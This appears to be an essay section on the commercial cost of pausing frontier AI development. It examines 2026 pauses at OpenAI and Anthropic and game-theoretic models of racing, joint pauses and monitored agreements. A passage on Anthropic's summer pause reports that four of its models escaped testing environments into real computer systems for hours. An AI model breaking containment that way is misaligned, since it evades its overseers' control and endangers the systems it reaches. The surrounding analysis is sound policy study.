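OpenAI lost some weeks of sales of a new model, and Google and Anthropic stayed in the lead longer, but OpenAI was soon competing for first place again. There is no public revenue figure for the months after the September pause. In November, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its public share offering until 2027. Both the pauses and falling technology shares may have contributed to the postponement.

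### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June, a US government export-control order forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 offline. Unlike a shutdown that spares commercial service, the order cut customers off from the best model but in principle left Anthropic able to continue its research.

Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days when it was suspended. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* argues that three days is too short for anyone to come to depend on a model, and that two annualized revenue figures about ten weeks apart cannot isolate the effect of a 19-day suspension. The source is an investors' newsletter, but the reasoning is sound. If Anthropic's annualized revenue did grow from $47 billion to more than $65 billion between May and July, it might have grown faster without the order, and nobody can tell by how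 much.

The quarterly figures don't show a cost either. Most of the suspension fell in June, at the end of a quarter in which revenue grew by 144%. Growth slowed in the next quarter, when customers could use Fable again for nearly all of it. Some may have left in June and not come back, but Zvi's explanations seem more likely.

The suspension could also have hurt Anthropic by frightening investors. The forecaster FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would price its shares by 21 May 2027 from about 88% to about 78%. It was less worried about lost customers than about Anthropic having to tell investors that the government could switch off its best product at short notice. Anthropic sold its shares in November and raised $81 billion, the largest offering on record, so the order does not seem to have delayed the sale much, if at all.

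### Anthropic's own delays

Anthropic's summer pause followed tests in which four of its models got out of their testing environments and into real computer systems, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company then suspended some hacking tests and paused the riskier environments in which its models practised tasks. The pause probably doesn't explain the weak third quarter, because several of the models people complained about were already on sale by then, and a pause in training mostly affects later models. Zvi thought the next important model, Opus 5.5, would restore Anthropic's growth.

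In the October prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic also disclosed that it had delayed the first stage of training a new model by more than a month while it improved its protection against theft. It warned that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. The warning is weak evidence of the real cost, because companies list almost anything that might go wrong in a prospectus, and Anthropic's list of risks ran to about 94 pages.

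On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed this stage for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He called the delay "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It could last longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its security and alignment by January. The October and November disclosures may refer to the same delay or two different ones.

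Anthropic has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and it limited its own employees' use of one model while testing it further, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic's researchers now have to wait 14 days before using it to build the next one, except for safety work. This should delay the company's progress by much less than two weeks each time, since the researchers still have the previous model.

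Moving staff could set Anthropic back more. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. A hundred people are only about 2% of the company's 5,300 employees, but they come from the teams that build its models. The first group's move is indefinite, so Anthropic will have fewer people making its models more capable even after training resumes.

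A delay saves Anthropic little money, because it has to pay most of its big cloud suppliers whether it uses the chips or not. It owes about $69.8 billion on its infrastructure commitments in the 12 months from September 2026, or roughly $8 billion every six weeks. Using the idle chips to serve customers would bring in some revenue now, but Anthropic would lose revenue later because the next model would arrive late.

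### What investors made of it

Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on the day Amodei announced the delay and closed up 15.9%, at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If investors had thought the company would lose its place in the race because of a six-week delay, the price should have fallen.

But rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed them, and some experts thought they were exaggerated, but investors might still have bought shares because they decided its technology was further ahead than they had thought. They might also have welcomed a lower risk of an expensive accident. Anyone who had read the October prospectus already knew that Anthropic was willing to delay training for more than a month. We can't tell from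 one day's share price how much each of these mattered.

The share sale is somewhat better evidence. Investors put $81 billion into Anthropic after it had told them about its delays, the escaped models and the risk of falling behind, so they evidently didn't think a delay of that length was ruinous. They did push for a lower price. According to the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, they wanted to value the company at $1.5 trillion to $1.6 trillion, instead of the $2 trillion it first had in mind, because they were worried about the market and the cost of AI generally.

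### Why the cases prove little

All these stops were short compared with the three-month shutdown in question. At the frontier's recent pace on Epoch's index, a company that made no progress would lose half a point in two weeks and about 1.6 points in six weeks. Half a point is too small a change to detect reliably on the index. OpenAI's two-week pause therefore would not have shown up even if all work at the company had stopped, and most of it continued.

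Revenue is no better as a measure. Anthropic's revenue grew by half or more than doubled, or came close, in each quarter of 2026, while the company changed its prices, released new models and lost the use of one by government order. A stop would have to reduce revenue a great deal before anyone could detect its effect.

The two companies also slowed down at about the same time. OpenAI paused in the summer while Anthropic was holding back its riskier training, so neither had a clear chance to pull ahead. Google seems to have kept going. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay. Google says one of them ranked first on an index of coding ability. Google also led a broader index until Anthropic overtook it in November. The companies that paused may have lost a little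 ground, but models were replacing one another at about that rate before anyone stopped.

A company can also choose when to stop, and it will tend to do so when stopping does it little harm. Anthropic delayed its next model when it had one of the best models on sale and more than $140 billion in cash and similar assets. A six-week delay would have done much more harm to a company that was already losing customers and running out of money. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, but he gives no figures showing how much.

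The cost of the November delay has hardly begun to appear. A model whose training starts in January will need weeks or months of training and then more time for testing, so customers would not have been using it before 2027 even without the delay. If Anthropic loses sales because of the delay, it will probably be in the spring or later, when a rival releases something that Anthropic would otherwise have matched.

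These stops also came before AI could do most of the work of AI research. As Zvi reads the prospectus, Anthropic plans to have AI build its own successors and tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If it works, losing six weeks could hurt a company far more in a few years than it did in 2026, when a company that had fallen behind could hope to catch up with its next release.

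## How leaders and laggards weigh the same pause

The effect of a three-month pause on a developer depends on how far ahead or behind it is when the pause begins. In a simple example, three developers each race against a single rival. The first is seven months ahead, the second is one month ahead, and the third is six months behind. If each pauses alone and loses three months to its rival, the first ends up four months ahead, the second two months behind, and the third nine months behind.

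### If only first place pays

Suppose the first developer to finish gets a prize worth 100 and its rival gets nothing. If whoever is ahead always wins, a developer seven months ahead loses nothing by pausing, because it still finishes first. A developer six months behind also loses nothing, because it wouldn't have won anyway. A developer one month ahead loses the whole prize, because its rival overtakes it during the pause.

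Research also involves luck, so a lead makes winning likelier without guaranteeing it. A common formula for this is

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*L*/*s*)).

Here *e* is about 2.718, and *L* is the lead in months, which is negative for a laggard. Luck matters more when *s* is larger. A lead of *s* months gives a 73% chance of winning. The table shows each developer's chance before and after it pauses.

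| Position before the pause | No luck | Some luck (*s* = 2) | Much luck (*s* = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven months ahead | 100% → 100% | 97% → 88% | 76% → 66% |
| One month ahead | 100% → 0% | 62% → 27% | 54% → 42% |
| Six months behind | 0% → 0% | 5% → 1% | 27% → 18% |

When luck plays some part in the race, the developer one month ahead gives up 35 points of the prize by pausing, about four times as much as the developer seven months ahead and ten times as much as the laggard. When luck plays a large part, even the laggard has a real chance of winning, and all three give up between 9 and 12 points.

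A laggard might also be working on a risky idea that could put it in the lead. If the idea has a 5% chance of succeeding each month and the race has a year to run, a three-month pause cuts the chance of success from 46% to 37%. A distant laggard without such an idea loses very little by pausing.

The developers may still want to pause if their AI is dangerous. Suppose a pause would remove the danger completely, each developer thinks its rival's win would be as bad as a disaster, and luck plays some part in the race. Then the developer seven months ahead should pause alone if it puts the chance of disaster above 9%, while the developer one month ahead should do so only if it puts the chance above 57%.

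For the laggard the figure is 77%, because pausing removes most of its small chance of winning. But that chance is worth less than 5 points, so the leader should need to offer little to compensate for its loss. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a deal like this, in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

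### If the reward falls smoothly

So far, AI companies' revenue looks more like a reward that varies with a company's position in the race than a single prize for the winner. Suppose a developer tied with its rival earns 100 a year, and each month of lead raises its income by 3%.

| Position before the pause | Income before | Income after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven months ahead | 123 | 113 | 10 |
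| One month ahead | 103 | 94 | 9 |
| Six months behind | 84 | 77 | 7 |

Each developer loses 8.5% of its income for as long as it stays three months behind where it would otherwise have been. The developer seven months ahead now loses the most money, and being one month ahead has no special significance. The 3% is arbitrary, but any constant percentage would give all three the same proportional loss.

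### If everyone pauses

A joint three-month pause preserves each developer's lead or lag, provided that laggards also stop copying the leaders. If there is a single prize, each developer's chance of winning it is unchanged, and the winner gets it three months later. If income instead falls smoothly with lag, each developer keeps its present share of the market for three months longer.

If only first place has value, the developer one month ahead gains the most from turning a unilateral pause into a joint one. It has good reason to ask everyone to pause while refusing to pause alone.

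The laggard would much prefer the leader to pause alone. The laggard would then be three months behind instead of six, and with some luck its chance of winning would rise from 5% to 18%. A joint pause denies it that gain. If the laggard had been catching up anyway, a joint pause also makes it sell a weaker model for three more months, which could put it out of business if it is short of money.

### How much safety a lead can buy

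*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models developers who can skimp on safety to win. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

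The winner gets 1 if its AI works, and everyone gets 0 in a disaster. A team that loses to a rival whose AI works gets 1 − *E*, where *E* is the enmity between the teams. When *E* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead allows. Suppose the leader is ahead by *Δ* and chooses safety *S*. To overtake it, the second team would have to reduce its own safety below *S* − *Δ*, and that is also the most it could then expect to gain. If it lets the leader win, it gets *S* × (1 − *E*). It has no reason to compete as long as

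*S* ≤ *Δ* ÷ *E*.

At an enmity of 1, a leader ahead by 0.7 runs a 30% risk of disaster, and one ahead by 0.1 runs a 90% risk. At an enmity of 0.5, the risks are zero and 80%. Both leaders would like to be careful, but the one with the narrow lead can take few precautions without losing it. Reducing enmity lowers the risk for both, because a rival that minds losing less is less willing to risk disaster to win.

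More knowledge can make this race more dangerous. A team that knows it has a close rival has a reason to cut safety, while one that knows nothing has to choose for the average case. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give a zero risk of disaster if the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if everyone knows everything. With five teams, the risk is 60% if they know nothing and about 67% in the other two cases.

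Here the highest score always wins, as in the table's "no luck" column. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to a similar race between two countries in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, using the same type of formula as the table. They call a race more decisive if a small lead gives a larger chance of winning, and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

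They also find that when capabilities are public, countries that learn they are far apart compete less, while countries that learn they are close may drastically cut safety. On balance, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is very decisive. Whether developers should reveal their progress therefore depends partly on how much a small lead is worth.

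Not knowing a rival's progress can also do harm, because a country may race against a rival that is making little progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing to help develop the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

The danger also rises when carelessness by either country, not just the winner, can cause a disaster. Each country then bears the whole burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with the other. This is probably the more realistic case for AI, since a laggard's model can do harm without being the best in the world.

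### How hard leaders and laggards try

A pause can also change how hard the rivals work. Economists have studied this in patent races, where the first company to make an invention gets the right to exploit it. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader works harder than the follower, and that efforts rise as the gap closes. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, got a similar result for a two-stage race, in which both companies work harder if the follower draws level.

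A follower may also give up altogether. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983), even a tiny head start can drive a rival out if both would lose money by racing and the leader can ensure it stays ahead. To stay in, the follower needs a chance to become the favourite, not just some chance of a lucky discovery. It could become the favourite if research proceeds in stages and it might finish a stage first, or if the leader sees the follower's progress only after a delay.

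If a rival has given up, its competitor loses little by pausing, though a long enough pause might bring the rival back. Harris and Vickers (1985) found in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. AI developers seem far from that situation. They hide new models for weeks or months, and a new method such as reasoning can open a new stage of the race, so laggards have reason to keep going. If a developer one month ahead pauses for three months, it ends up two months behind. The race is still close, and both companies will probably work as hard as they can.

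Laboratory experiments give some support to the claim that close rivals try hardest, but the claim that laggards lose heart looks weaker. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, had people play a version of Harris and Vickers's 1987 race. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were only moderately behind, and wide gaps did not turn the race into a near-monopoly. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found that players made the most effort on average when they were tied. Neither experiment could reproduce what is at stake for a company or a government.

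How a laggard uses a risky technology may matter more than how hard it works to develop one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models countries deciding whether to deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds back unless it catches up with the leader. A very hostile laggard that is close behind may cut corners before it catches up. A leader that pauses long enough for a cautious rival to catch up might therefore cause that rival to deploy.

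### Slowing down without an agreement

In most of these models, nobody gains by slowing down unless the rival is far behind. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down anyway. Each company can set its speed anywhere from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, less than 1. The companies face no danger while the best AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, they risk a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits.

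A company's profit grows with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*. If both companies race instead of keeping pace with safety research, each one's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*). If the rival is going to race regardless, a company's own racing adds (1 − *g*) × *α*, which is more. What happens depends on how the risk from racing compares with these two amounts:

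- If the risk is below the smaller amount, the companies race, and they cannot keep up a safe pace together.
- If it is between the two, either outcome can last. Each company races if it expects the other to race forever, and slows down if it expects the other to do the same.
- If it is above the larger amount, constant racing by both companies is no longer stable, because each would gain by slowing down for a while even if the other did not.

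In one of the paper's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is a half, so the two amounts are 0.5 and 1, and the risk is 0.9. The leader has a small lead and is at the limit of what is safe. If it slows down until its rival catches up and the rival then slows down too, both stay safe and earn more than they would by racing. But if the rival never slows down, the leader earns 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. That loss is enough for a company that cares only about profit to choose racing.

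In this model, restraint means that the leader waits while the follower moves at full speed until it catches up, so the leader gives up its lead in exchange for a safe pace. The leader won't do this if safety research is too far behind, because it would have to wait too long and would be exposed to danger in the meantime. Faster safety research makes restraint easier, since a company that keeps pace with the research gives up less growth.

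Secrecy makes restraint harder because a company that keeps new models internal for a while can race without its rival noticing. With *g* at a half, six weeks of secrecy would give it a three-week lead. In the middle range of risk, a safe pace can last only if the period of secrecy is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators who can report on unreleased models.

This seems to contradict Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who found that more information makes a race more dangerous. But the teams in their model choose a level of safety only once. Fudenberg and Koh's model lets companies respond to what they see, so a company that speeds up has to expect its rival to do the same. This model better fits a pause that developers can begin and end at will, but it has only two companies and takes the speed of safety research as given.

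### Gan's agreement game

Gan's model of an agreement between two countries shows why a promise to pause may need monitoring. The game is symmetric, so the table gives only one country's payoffs.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

These payoffs are illustrative. Gan gives survival a value of 1 and sole control of the technology a value of 4, and says no evidence guides either choice. Control is split equally if both countries pause or both advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each country gets 90% of 3, minus 0.2, which is 2.5. A country that advances alone gets 80% of 5, minus 0.8, which is 3.2.

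Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. If the rival pauses, a country gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If the rival advances, it gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Both countries therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although they would get 2.5 each if both paused.

In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, each country would hold back if it were sure the other would too, but in Gan's game that assurance makes cheating more attractive. The games differ mainly in the payoff from racing alone. If racing alone carried more than a 34% chance of catastrophe, instead of 20%, its payoff in Gan's game would fall below 2.5, and trust would be enough for both countries to hold back.

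Otherwise, inspectors have to make cheating not worth the risk. If they catch the cheat in time, its rival resumes work and both countries get 1.0. If they don't, the cheat gets 3.2. A country that expects a 32% chance of being caught in time has no reason to cheat, because cheating would get it 2.5 on average, no more than keeping to the pause. That is a low standard, and a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

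Inspectors have to catch a secret project before it overtakes the leader, and they have less time to do so as the pause goes on. In Gan's standard case, a follower six months behind would at first need 12 months to overtake. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret project that starts later has more compute and closes the gap faster, even though the gap between their AI systems has not changed. Inspectors then have to work harder, which costs more.

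| Months since the pause began | Months a secret project needs to catch up | Payoff from pausing, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, each country gets less from pausing than the 1.0 it would get from an open race, so neither has a reason to continue. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement worthwhile until month 31.8, while doubling it makes the agreement not worth starting. If a country needs two months to restart its own work after catching the other cheating, the agreement stops being worthwhile at month 10.9. Requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research keeps it worthwhile until month 25.5, because the pause then makes them safer and is worth more to them.

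A three-month joint pause would end long before any of these limits. If a follower needed 12 months to overtake, cheating during the pause would only narrow the gap. Close rivals are harder to restrain. Gan's equations imply that a rival one month behind, with equal compute, could overtake in less than a month. If two rivals are exactly level, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead, so the agreement can work only if a small lead is not decisive. At Gan's standard cost of monitoring, that agreement can't work even at the start if a six-month lead would be decisive, but it can last a little over a year if a lead must reach 12 months to be decisive.

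Each country also has to believe that the other would resume racing if it caught a cheat. In Gan's example it would, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting is worth 0.6. If governments took seriously the much higher risks in his takeoff model, the leader would at first prefer to wait even after catching a cheat, so no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. The threat to resume would become believable only after about six months, once safety research had made a race easier to survive.

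The main benefit of including the rival in a pause of a year or so may be that it preserves the leader's lead. In Gan's takeoff model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. It falls to 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research, and to 27% if both do. But these figures assume that whichever country finishes first ends the danger from the other. If the follower completes its own takeoff regardless, the leader's pause leaves the risk at 94%, and what the follower does about safety matters far more.

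### What companies and governments want

Anthropic's stated policy resembles the example in which only first place has any value. In February 2026, Semafor reported that the company would no longer commit to pausing if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under that rule, a developer seven months ahead could pause, while one a month ahead would keep going. But in November Anthropic delayed training its next model although its American rivals were close behind. It may have thought the danger was serious enough to justify the sacrifice, or that losing first place for a while would do it little harm.

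According to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all say they support slowing down together, though they disagree about how to do it. The top American companies are so close to one another that each has a lot to lose by pausing alone and much less by pausing with the others.

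Companies further back object that a freeze would protect the leaders. David Bellamy works at the Institute of Foundation Models, an open-source AI developer backed by the United Arab Emirates. He puts its model about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, the same distance as the laggard in the example. He told NPR that in an industry-wide freeze, whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said a privately coordinated slowdown would "lock in the advantage" of the few companies with the most compute, money and customers. The San Francisco company Perplexity said people should be sceptical whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its market position.

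A company six months behind the leaders would still be six months behind after a three-month freeze, so the strongest form of the complaint is about money. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares when Bellamy spoke. If the leaders can raise capital during a freeze because they have the best models, they can buy more chips and pull further ahead afterwards. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, warned that smaller companies locked out of a market have to close or sell themselves to a bigger company. Three months seems too short to force many companies to do either, but a freeze with no end date could.

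Customers may object as well. In September 2026, four people who use AI products filed a federal lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to slow AI development. They say the deal will slow improvements to the subscriptions they pay for. Several chief executives have said they would like to slow down, but that alone does not amount to a deal. Still, the plaintiffs point to a real drawback of a joint pause, which is that customers can't switch to a competitor that is still improving, as they could if only one company paused. A limit set by the government would not require competitors to make a deal.

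In the United States, Trump has been the loudest opponent of a slowdown, writing that "the only one that is happy about it is China." That would be fair if the United States paused without China, though China would then have less to copy. Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, proposes a negotiated freeze in which both countries stop training and releasing new models until they can ensure that AI will not escape human control.

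If China's government cares more about using AI across the economy than about reaching the frontier, as Chan testified, a three-month freeze would do it little harm. But China would gain more if America slowed down alone, so it has a reason to wait and see. Amodei says an agreement with China must be either strictly verifiable or so limited that cheating would not threaten a country's survival. By Gan's figures, a three-month pause might be limited enough if China is six months behind, but not if the two countries are nearly level.

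None of this shows whether the leading companies are sincere. A company that feared its own technology but would lose its place by stopping alone would ask for a joint pause, and so would a company that only wanted to protect its lead. The same executive can want both. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies slow down purely to protect their profits, and the public is still safer as a result. The critics have interests too, since a company that is behind wants the chance to catch up whether or not a freeze would be wise.

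The terms leaders would accept are better evidence of their motives than their statements of support. A rule could cap capability and let laggards keep working until they reached the cap, much as the follower does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. That would answer most of Cohere's complaint, but the leaders would lose their lead, so a company that wanted a slowdown only to stay in front would oppose it. It would also bring more companies to the frontier, where each would have several close rivals once the cap was lifted. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, developers take the least care under those conditions.
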